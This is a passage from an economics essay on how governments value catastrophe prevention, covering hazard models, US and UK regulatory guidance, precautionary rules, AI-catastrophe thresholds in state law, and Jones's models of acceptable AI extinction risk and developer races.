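The model assumes that catastrophes happen independently, but a warmer climate can bring more floods and storms. Martin and Pindyck can allow for a policy that prevents two catastrophes at once by treating them as one. If the surveillance that stops nuclear terrorism also stopped bioterrorism, for example, a society with a γ of 4 should avert both, since averting the second would cost nothing extra. This approach doesn't cover cases where one disaster makes another more likely.

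The constant hazard rate suits earthquakes better than climate change. Martin and Pindyck concede that a climate catastrophe is more likely to occur later than sooner and might happen only once, and they analyse one-time events in a separate appendix. The main model also assumes that survivors can go on paying the tax, so it doesn't cover extinction. It treats every loss as permanent, although Martin and Pindyck cite evidence in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that countries regain about half of the output they lose in a slump. Allowing for recovery would lower the WTP to avert slumps and reduce the background risk that raises the WTP to avert pandemics.

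Tsur and Zemel (2016) dropped the constant hazard rate in *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats*. In their model, policy changes how likely each catastrophe is, and prevention can build up gradually. The best long-run policy for each threat depends on the damage it would do, how strongly its hazard responds to prevention, and a natural rate of degradation. *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (2021) reviews later attempts to include catastrophic events in large numerical models of climate change.

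### Preventing part of a catastrophe

Governments can rarely eliminate a catastrophe, but they can often make it less likely. In the 2015 model, cutting a catastrophe's hazard rate by a share p yields p times B, the benefit of eliminating it. Measured in consumption, however, the first part of the reduction is worth the most. At a γ of 4, halving the frequency of mega-viruses is worth 21 percent of consumption, about two-thirds of the 31 percent for eliminating them.

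The best policy then depends on how costs rise as a hazard is reduced further. As a benchmark, Martin and Pindyck assume that cutting a hazard by 10 percent and then by another 20 percent costs the same as cutting it by 30 percent at once. Society should then normally avert each catastrophe completely or not at all, with at most one exception. But if the first steps are very cheap and the last ones prohibitively expensive, it should do something about every catastrophe, though less than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

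The second assumption looks more realistic for pandemics. The vaccine factories that Glennerster and colleagues proposed would cost the equivalent of about $7 billion a year, less than 0.01 percent of world income, and prevent about 5 percent of expected losses. In Martin and Pindyck's benchmark, a 5 percent cut in losses would cost about 0.1 percent of consumption, more than ten times as much. By their figures for a γ of 2, it would be worth about 0.9 percent. A project that cheap passes the hurdle whatever else is on the list, so a government can build the factories without first comparing all 128 combinations. The interdependence matters most for projects that cost whole percentage points of consumption, such as deep cuts in emissions or the inspection of every shipping container.

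## Government rules and laws for catastrophes whose odds are unknown

Cost-benefit analysis requires a probability, and for many catastrophes regulators don't have one they could defend. They can ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a safety measure's benefits to exceed its costs, or they can follow a rule that doesn't use probabilities. Some recent laws define a catastrophe by its death toll or damage without specifying a probability.

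### The American manual

US agencies analyse major regulations under Circular A-4, a manual from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003) asked for comments on emerging risks, homeland security rules and guidelines for regulatory analysis. OMB issued the manual that September. It requires agencies to analyse uncertainty formally when a rule has yearly effects of $1 billion or more. Agencies should normally assume that society is risk neutral, so only the expected loss matters. If the science is too uncertain for probabilities, they can present separate scenarios without estimating how likely each is.

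Officials who compare scenarios must still decide how much weight each one deserves before they can decide whether to adopt a rule. For example, a $1 billion rule might prevent no damage in one scenario and $50 billion in another. According to Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), cost-benefit analysis has a blind spot when analysts can't quantify probabilities, and OMB's 2003 guidance on such cases is vague and may already have been out of date when it was issued.

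In November 2023 OMB revised its manual to tell agencies not to leave out an effect just because their estimate of it was highly uncertain, since a rough estimate is often more accurate than zero. OMB also replaced the standard discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a main rate of 2 percent, and let agencies give more weight to money gained or lost by poorer people. The weights used an elasticity of 1.4, which works like relative risk aversion, so a dollar counted 2.6 times as much for someone with half the median income as for someone with the median income.

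The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. That month President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Dudley, who studies regulation at George Washington University, reports that OMB rescinded the revision in February, so the 2003 version is in force again.

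Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it limits the total cost of new rules. Because the limit ignores benefits, a rule that prevented a $500 billion disaster would count against it as much as an equally expensive rule that prevented nothing. The order exempts regulations concerning national or homeland security functions. This would cover many rules against terrorism but probably not rules on reactor safety.

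The Environmental Protection Agency's 2026 decision to stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cleaner air also conflicts with the principle OMB adopted in 2023. But the manual doesn't control every decision. As Mondaq points out, Congress told the agency to set air pollution standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health. Other agencies have their own cost tests, such as the backfit rule for reactors.

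Britain's Treasury accounts for catastrophes partly through the discount rate. In the 2022 edition of its *Green Book*, the standard rate of 3.5 percent includes 1 percentage point for the risk of an event that would wipe out a project's returns or change them unpredictably. A constant risk of 1 percent a year implies a 63 percent chance of such an event within a century. Including this risk in the discount rate is a sensible way to value a railway that might not survive, but officials need a separate estimate to value a policy that makes the catastrophe less likely.

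### How likely the catastrophe would have to be

Break-even analysis finds the lowest probability at which a measure pays for itself. OMB recommends it when agencies can't quantify an important benefit. If a measure costs C and removes a share r of the yearly chance of a loss L, it breaks even when that chance is

p = C / (r × L)

Suppose a $1 billion measure would halve the yearly chance of a $500 billion loss. The break-even chance, p, is then $1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $500 billion), or 0.4 percent. If the chance without the measure is higher than p, the measure's expected benefit that year exceeds its cost. The table shows how p changes with the other two inputs.

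| Loss | Measure removes 50% of the risk | Measure removes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 4% | 20% |
| $500 billion | 0.4% | 2% |
| $5 trillion | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis to compare the cost of its own rules with the losses from hypothetical attacks. In 2011 the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller applied the method to the full-body scanners that the government was installing at American airports, which were expected to reach a cost of $1.2 billion a year. They assumed that a successful attack on an airliner would cost between $2 billion and $50 billion, and that the scanners would reduce the risk by 5 to 10 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, the scanners break even at $1.2 billion ÷ (0.075 × $26 billion), or about 0.6 attacks a year. Stewart and Mueller concluded that the scanners'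 benefits would exceed their cost only if, without them, more than one attack every two years would originate at American airports.

That is far more attacks than the record suggests, but the result depends on the assumption that the scanners remove only 7.5 percent of the risk. If they removed half, one attack every 11 years would be enough for them to break even. Critics rightly object that break-even analysis still depends on judgment. Analysts have to estimate the loss and how well the measure works, which is hard when terrorists can switch to another target. Someone must then decide whether the real probability is above the break-even figure. The method is most useful when that figure is far outside the plausible range. If it is 0.4 percent a year for an event that has never happened, officials can defend either decision.

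### Rules that don't use probabilities

Some governments and scholars favour precaution when the odds are unknown. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, countries agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This principle is compatible with cost-benefit analysis because it allows costs to be weighed. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would stop an activity until its supporters prove that it is safe.

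Another rule, which philosophers call maximin, is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. A government deciding whether to allow a new technology freely, allow it with safeguards or ban it would compare the worst outcome of each option.

| Policy | Result if the technology is safe | Result if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Allow freely | Gain of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
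| Allow with safeguards | Gain of $60 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

To maximize expected value, the government should allow the technology freely if the chance that it is dangerous is below 0.44 percent, require safeguards if the chance is between 0.44 and 5.7 percent, and ban it if the chance is higher. Under maximin, the government would ban it whatever the chance. If the chance of danger were 1 in a billion, following maximin would mean giving up $100 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

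The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, is reasonable only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. He took these conditions from John Rawls. A society that hardly needed a new technology's $60 billion gain and couldn't survive the $1 trillion loss it risked might meet them. A poor country considering a new crop during a famine would not, because the gain matters too much.

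Sunstein proposed a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. In its mildest form, regulators give full weight to the expected loss from catastrophes even when they are very unlikely, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis done properly. In a stronger form, regulators also pay for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss. For example, if a technology has a 0.2 percent chance of being dangerous, its expected value might be about $80 billion if allowed freely and $58 billion if allowed with safeguards. A regulator could still require the safeguards and treat the $22 billion difference as an insurance premium. When probabilities are truly unknown, Sunstein would consider maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst case, but not if avoiding the worst case costs too much.

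Economists can justify part of this margin without a new principle. If the $10 trillion loss would be half of the society's annual consumption and relative risk aversion is 2, the government should require safeguards once the chance of danger exceeds 0.21 percent, rather than 0.44 percent. Officials can use this calculation to decide how large a premium to pay, while Sunstein's principle leaves the amount to their judgment. But the calculation requires a probability, and his principle is meant for cases where nobody has one.

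Sunstein himself objects to stronger precaution on the grounds that precautions carry risks too. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its reactors and replaced their output with fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, and that more people died as a result than died from the accident.

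Precaution can also carry catastrophic risks. Suppose the technology in the table is a way of making vaccines, and without it a pandemic could cause a loss of $20 trillion. A ban would then have the worst possible outcome, so under maximin the best choice is to allow the technology with safeguards. Thinking of another disaster could change the answer again. If every option could conceivably end in extinction, maximin can't choose between them. Adding a scenario can also change expected value, but an unlikely scenario changes it only a little unless the loss is enormous.

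### What people now alive should want to spend

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophes than the United States does now. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century, they use Toby Ord's estimates of 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

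1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%

If the rate is constant, this is 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccines, protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Their estimates add up to about $320 billion, and they allow for $400 billion. They expect the programme to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 in every 9 people, each American's risk would fall by about 0.055 points. The calculation is:

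- lives saved: 330 million × 0.055% = 181,500
- value at $7 million per life: $1.27 trillion
- value after discounting at 7 percent for ten years: $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, which makes the benefit to them $517 billion, still more than the cost. Most of these assumptions are cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range in 2021, 7 percent is the higher of OMB's two rates, and the calculation leaves out foreign lives and smaller disasters. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

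Using the value of a statistical life is reasonable here because the reduction in each person's risk, spread over ten years, is about 1 in 18,000 a year, close to the risks for which economists have evidence. The estimate that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is weaker. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This restates the estimate more vividly but doesn't support it.

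A break-even calculation shows how much the result depends on this step. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion, a $400 billion programme must reduce it by 0.077 percentage points to break even. That is 4 percent of the total risk if Ord's estimates are right, but 42 percent if the true risk is a tenth as high. The reduction needed to break even also differs widely between parts of the programme.

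| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years | Risk per decade, from Ord's estimates | Share of that risk it must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear risk | $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Pandemics | $300 billion | 0.3% | 19% |

The AI and nuclear parts are cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test even if Ord's estimates are ten times too high, provided the money has some effect. The pandemic part accounts for most of the cost and is the least certain to pass. However, Ord's 3 percent covers only pandemics that would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, so the 19 percent is probably too high. Shulman and Thornley also make a separate argument for this part, citing an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, reducing the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8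 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, while the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. This argument doesn't depend on any forecast of an unprecedented disaster, but it assumes that the measures can prevent a fifth of ordinary severe pandemics.

In the cautious version, the programme's benefits only slightly exceed its costs. If raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy $1.25, a figure OMB has used in evaluating federal spending, the $400 billion programme costs $500 billion, and the benefits to Americans now alive barely exceed that. Valuing each healthy year of life at $100,000, as some health economists do, gives a benefit of $412 billion even when future Americans are counted. At $50,000 a year, an older and more demanding standard, the programme as a whole would fail unless it reduced the risk by about 0.2 points. The case for spending more is strong for the cheapest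 measures but weaker for the full $400 billion.

### People who would never be born

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of the main argument for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And if governments did accept this, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, for example, or pay researchers to stop developing useful technologies. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government can't base its policy on this view because voters would reject those sacrifices.

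Climate policy already counts future people, but most of them will exist whatever governments do, whereas extinction would prevent future people from being born. Some philosophers hold that preventing births harms nobody, because nobody exists to be worse off. Longtermists, who give great weight to the long-term future, reply that a world with many more happy lives is better even if its absence would harm no particular person.

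How much these lives add to the calculation depends on the discount rate. About 130 million people are born each year. At a discount rate of 3 percent and a constant value per life, losing all future births is equivalent to losing 4.3 billion people today, about half the present population. At 0.1 percent, it is equivalent to losing 130 billion. The calculation therefore justifies extreme sacrifices only if governments count future births and discount them very little. Many longtermists reject discounting because they see no reason a life should be worth less because it starts later.

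Shulman and Thornley also argue that ignoring future generations would change little in practice. The measures that most reduce the risk of extinction, such as AI safety research and better detection of pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Further measures achieve less because they overlap with those already in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the first chance would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Detection that halves the second chance would also reduce it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 points if safer research had already halved the first.

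Refuges, where a few survivors could later rebuild civilization, are a harder case because they would save few people alive today and so have little value in an ordinary analysis. Shulman and Thornley would justify funding them by counting altruistic willingness to pay, the amount citizens would give for moral causes that don't benefit them. At $5 per American, this comes to $1.65 billion a year. The US Department of Justice has similarly counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

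A longtermist can reply that this measures how much living people care about future ones, not how much future lives are worth. Opinions also change easily. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23 to 50 percent when researchers prompted them to think about long-term consequences. But a government needs the consent of voters, and it doesn't have to settle this dispute before adopting the cheap measures. Jones's model of spending on AI risk likewise doesn't depend on counting future generations.

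### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California and New York have adopted numerical definitions of an AI catastrophe. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers the AI models trained with the most computation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does certain things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escape its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher casualty threshold, but amendments brought the act close to California's text.

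| Law | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Replaced before taking effect |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | January 1, 2027 |

These thresholds are absolute amounts for a single incident, and they are small relative to California. More than 50 people die on the state's roads in a typical week, and $1 billion is less than a thousandth of its yearly output. Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths is 100 million times the law's threshold of 50. The law's two thresholds also differ in value. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths are worth $500 million, half the damage threshold, and the law counts a serious injury the same as a death.

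Neither law sets a probability limit, unlike Britain's rule for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but largely leaves them to judge initially what counts as a "material" risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't distinguish an incident that kills 51 people from one that kills everyone. It also excludes harm that builds up through many separate incidents, such as thousands of small frauds.

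A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to make developers look for dangers and report them, rather than to decide how much they should spend on safety. Nuclear regulators learned more from hundreds of minor failures than they could have from five core meltdowns. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses a definition without numbers, covering events that could seriously set back civilization worldwide. That definition fits the largest disasters better but would be of little use to a developer deciding which risks to report.

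## How much risk of AI catastrophe faster growth would justify

The California and New York laws define an AI catastrophe but leave open how much risk of one would be worth accepting for AI's benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an extreme case in which AI makes the economy grow much faster than ever before but might also kill everyone. He thinks these two possibilities go together, because an AI that could transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. The chance of extinction he finds acceptable ranges from zero to one in three or more, depending mainly on how much people gain from becoming very rich and whether AI would also help them live longer.

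### When to stop using AI

Suppose AI raises consumption per person at a rate g for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Society then chooses T to maximize

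e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is the utility of a year of life and being dead counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate scale every option equally, so they don't affect the choice.

One more year of use is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of an extra unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing u(c), the whole utility of being alive. Society should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when

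v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today, the same as in the Covid-19 calculation by Hall and colleagues, with consumption of around $40,000 per person a year. If AI brings growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, g/δ is 10. Society should therefore use AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

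How long that takes depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If c is consumption relative to today's level, log utility (a γ of 1) makes v equal to 6 + ln c. For v to reach 10, ln c has to rise by 4, which means consumption has to grow to about 55 times today's level. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With a γ of 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

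| γ | Years of use at a risk of 1% a year | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction | Years of use at a risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

At a risk of 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't use AI at all, whatever its γ. The cutoff is a yearly risk of 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7 percent.

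Making AI safer can increase the total risk society accepts, because society then uses it for longer. If the yearly risk of extinction fell from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a society with log utility would use AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50 percent. With a γ of 2, it would use AI for 11 years and accept a total risk of about 5 percent.

The one-in-three gamble is also less attractive than it sounds, even with log utility. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if people survive, but the chance of survival is only 67 percent, so expected utility rises from 6 to 6.7. A safe doubling of consumption would raise it by the same amount.

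### Why being richer stops helping

With a γ of 2, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1/c. That is 6 today, and it can never exceed 7 however rich people become, so economists call the function bounded. Log utility has no upper bound, so enough growth can make up for almost any risk. The table shows the largest one-off chance of extinction worth accepting for a permanent rise in consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level.

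| Rise in consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10-fold | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 55-fold | 40.0% | 14.1% | 7.7% |
| Infinite | Anything short of certainty | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Jones finds log utility unappealing because of the result in the last row. Weitzman's infinite price for climate protection came from letting utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. A similar absurdity arises here because log utility rises without limit as consumption grows.

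The ceiling is less certain than it looks in the formula. Economists infer it from how people today trade money against small risks of death, and what money is worth to them depends on what it can buy. It would have been worth more to a medieval king if he could have bought antibiotics. If AI led to inventions that raised the ceiling from 7 to 9, someone with a γ of 2 would accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/9, or 33 percent. Bounded utility is a good reason not to risk extinction for more of the same goods, but a weaker one if AI would give people new kinds of goods.

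### If AI also lengthens lives

The most obvious invention of this kind is better medicine, and Jones built a second model to include it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, growth is either 10 percent or infinite, a case known as a singularity, and the death rate either stays at 1 percent or falls to 0.5 percent. Adopting AI carries a single chance of killing everyone immediately. The largest acceptable chance is

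δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

For a γ of 2, and per person alive at the start, welfare is

7/(r + m) − 1/(r + m + g)

where m is the death rate and r is the discount rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 1 percent. Without AI this comes to 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With 10 percent growth it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458 and the acceptable risk jumps to 29 percent.

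| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives justify more risk than higher consumption does, because extra years don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Halving the death rate raises the discounted length of life from 1/0.02 = 50 years to 1/0.015 = 67, a gain of a third. A 25 percent chance of losing everything would just cancel that gain. When γ is 2, no amount of extra consumption can match that gain, because it can raise the utility of each year by at most a sixth. Jones says deaths from AI and deaths from disease are in the same units, so only the total matters.

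A halved death rate means a life expectancy of 200 years, which is a large assumption. But even if AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the acceptable risk at a γ of 2 and 10 percent growth would be about 10 percent, twice the figure without any medical progress. If the halving were delayed by 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall only from 29 to 23 percent.

The 2023 draft of *The A.I. Dilemma* appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), give the acceptable risk as 33 percent with log utility, 2 percent or less with a γ of 2 or 3, and 25 percent with a γ of 3 if AI halves mortality. The 2023 draft gave 4.9 percent with a γ of 2, so the case for caution at that value is slightly stronger in the slides.

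A bigger difference concerns future generations. In the draft, giving them more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, because extinction then destroys more. With a γ of 2, the acceptable risk for a singularity drops from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent. The draft holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and a planner who hardly discounts the future will accept a very high risk of extinction in exchange for that growth.

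Jones's later model separates how people discount their own future from how society discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives by 1 percent a year, halving the death rate adds a third to the value of each person's life in every generation. The acceptable risk of extinction is then again about 25 percent, however much society discounts later generations, and even if it doesn't discount them at all. This is more believable than 91 percent, although it is still far more than most governments would knowingly accept.

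### Growth without AI, and waiting for safer AI

In Jones's first model, growth stops when people stop using AI. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, added ordinary growth of 2 percent a year whenever AI is off. With a γ just above 1, the best period of use fell from 37 years to 15. For log utility, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

where g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. AI now gets credit only for the growth it adds, and extinction also destroys the growth that would have happened anyway. With the same risk of 1 percent a year, a discount rate of 4 percent gives 15 years of use, and a discount rate of 1 percent gives none. So even the society with log utility, which seemed willing to gamble on almost anything, might refuse this gamble if it cares enough about the future.

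Society may also be able to wait until AI is safer. Jones acknowledges this and cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023), who showed that it can be best to delay adopting such a technology if its harms are partly irreversible. Suppose AI would raise consumption tenfold but has a probability q of having a flaw that would kill everyone, and five years of testing would reveal any flaw. With a γ of 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, waiting is better than adopting AI now if q is above 1.4 percent. If testing would catch only half of the flaws, the threshold rises to 2.5 percent. If testing would catch none, waiting would only postpone the benefits.

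How people learn about the danger therefore matters. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued in 2025 that the case for delay is weaker if regulators learn about harms by watching AI in use. This is a good argument for releasing systems whose mistakes people can correct, since a limited release could reveal more than another year of testing. It doesn't apply to a flaw that would go undetected until it killed everyone.

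Houlden also modelled a six-month pause, assuming that AI would bring 30 percent growth and that the pause would cut the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause improved welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9 percent. The largest gain in welfare was 3.27 percent, and the largest loss was about 0.4 percent. He then let society choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In some cases the best pause lasted 5 or 13 years, but in many the best choice seemed to be no pause.

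In August 2025 Houlden added a correction saying that his code for the best length of pause had stopped at local optima, which are choices better than those nearby but not always the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases. He left the original table in place, but it came from the uncorrected code and isn't reliable evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile. His model also assumes that the risk falls simply because time passes, whereas in practice somebody would have to use the time for safety research.

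Delaying superintelligence could harm people who would die before it arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares the decision to a patient's choice about a dangerous operation that could give her many more years in better health. Whether she should have it now depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. According to the essay, people alive today would plausibly live longer on average if superintelligence arrived reasonably soon. The comparison is fair for their own interests, but it leaves out later generations, who could also be lost in an AI catastrophe.

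### Why developers might go ahead anyway

*At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's suggestion that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. But in his model, their wealth alone would make them more cautious. If γ is 2, a founder who consumes 100 times the American average values a year of life at 699 times her annual consumption. For 10 percent growth, she would accept a risk of about 0.014 percent a year, compared with 0.9 percent if she had log utility. Any greater tolerance for risk must therefore come from lower risk aversion or from something other than consumption, such as fame or the belief that her company would be safer than its rivals.

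Jones also points to competition, and says AI companies don't account for the risks they impose on everyone else. A developer who would die in the catastrophe has a reason to avoid it, but a race can lead them to take the risk anyway. Suppose two developers can each work carefully, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, or fast, with a 10 percent chance. A fast developer always beats a careful one, and if they choose the same speed, each is equally likely to win. Only the winner's AI is dangerous. Each developer values staying alive at 100 and winning at a further 30. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

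| Own choice | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 113.9 | 90.0 |
| Fast | 117.0 | 103.5 |

Each developer does better by working fast, whatever the rival does, so both work fast and each gets 103.5. If both worked carefully, each would get 113.9.

If the rival is fast, being fast too is worthwhile for even the smallest prize, because a careful developer would lose the race without lowering the 10 percent risk. If the rival is careful, racing is worthwhile only when the prize is worth more than about 22 percent of the value of staying alive. With a smaller prize, two careful developers have no reason to speed up, provided that each can check what the other is doing. With a larger one, they need somebody to enforce an agreement.

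The result changes if the loser's AI is also dangerous, because a second fast developer then adds her own 10 percent risk to her rival's. In that case, being careful is the better choice even against a fast rival, as long as the prize is worth less than 20. So the fear of a shared catastrophe deters developers most when they believe their own restraint would reduce the total risk, and least when each believes someone else will build the same thing anyway.

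Developers may also disagree about the danger. Suppose an AI is unsafe, and five developers judge it independently, each with a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. This problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, can arise even if all five want to avoid extinction as much as anyone does, because the most optimistic developer decides for everybody.

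A developer has even less incentive to prevent a catastrophe that it would survive. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster costs ten times its value or a thousand times. The damages from the Fukushima disaster, for example, exceeded what the reactors' owner could pay.

### What the numbers leave out

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". He uses them to show how the answer depends on the inputs, and the effect is large, since using AI is worthwhile at 1 percent but not at 2 percent. The second model doesn't need a yearly risk, but applying its cutoff still requires an estimate of the actual risk.

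The timing of the risk also matters. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century averages about 0.1 percent a year. At that annual risk, the first model, with a γ of 2, would justify using AI for 27 years. If the 10 percent risk came all at once, it would be about twice the second model's limit of 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, but well below the limit of 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate.

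The growth rate is also a guess. In the first model, AI that carries a risk of 1 percent a year is worth using only if it brings growth of more than 6 percent. Jones notes that electricity, computers and the internet did not raise American growth above its long-run rate of about 2 percent, and that AI might only keep growth from slowing. In that case, the world would be accepting AI's risks for a much smaller benefit.

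These models use a single representative person, although people's interests differ. With a γ of 2 and a risk of 1 percent a year, someone with half the average American's consumption would want AI to run for 11 years and would accept an 11 percent chance of extinction. The average American would stop after 4.5 years, and someone with twice the average consumption wouldn't start. SIEPR reports Jones's view that poorer countries may therefore tolerate more AI risk than rich ones.

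That conclusion is sensible within limits, but the formula doesn't work for the very poor. With a γ of 2, the utility of a year of life falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Taken literally, the model implies that the billions of people who live on less than that are no better off alive than dead. To estimate what risk the whole world should accept, an economist would need a different utility function, or at least a different way of setting its level.

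The model doesn't require anyone's consent to the gamble. Cost-benefit analysts often defend a project that harms some people on the grounds that the winners could compensate them, but here compensation can be impossible. The first model accepts a 4.4 percent chance of extinction when γ is 2. Anyone who consumes more than about 3.2 times the American average would need a utility above the ceiling of 7 to make up for that risk, so no amount of money would be enough. Poorer people could in principle be compensated, but they couldn't opt out of the risk.

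The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, since each person's risk is the same in both cases. Jones concedes that many people see extinction as worse and that this could justify lower cutoffs.

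## How much to spend, and how long to delay, to reduce AI risk

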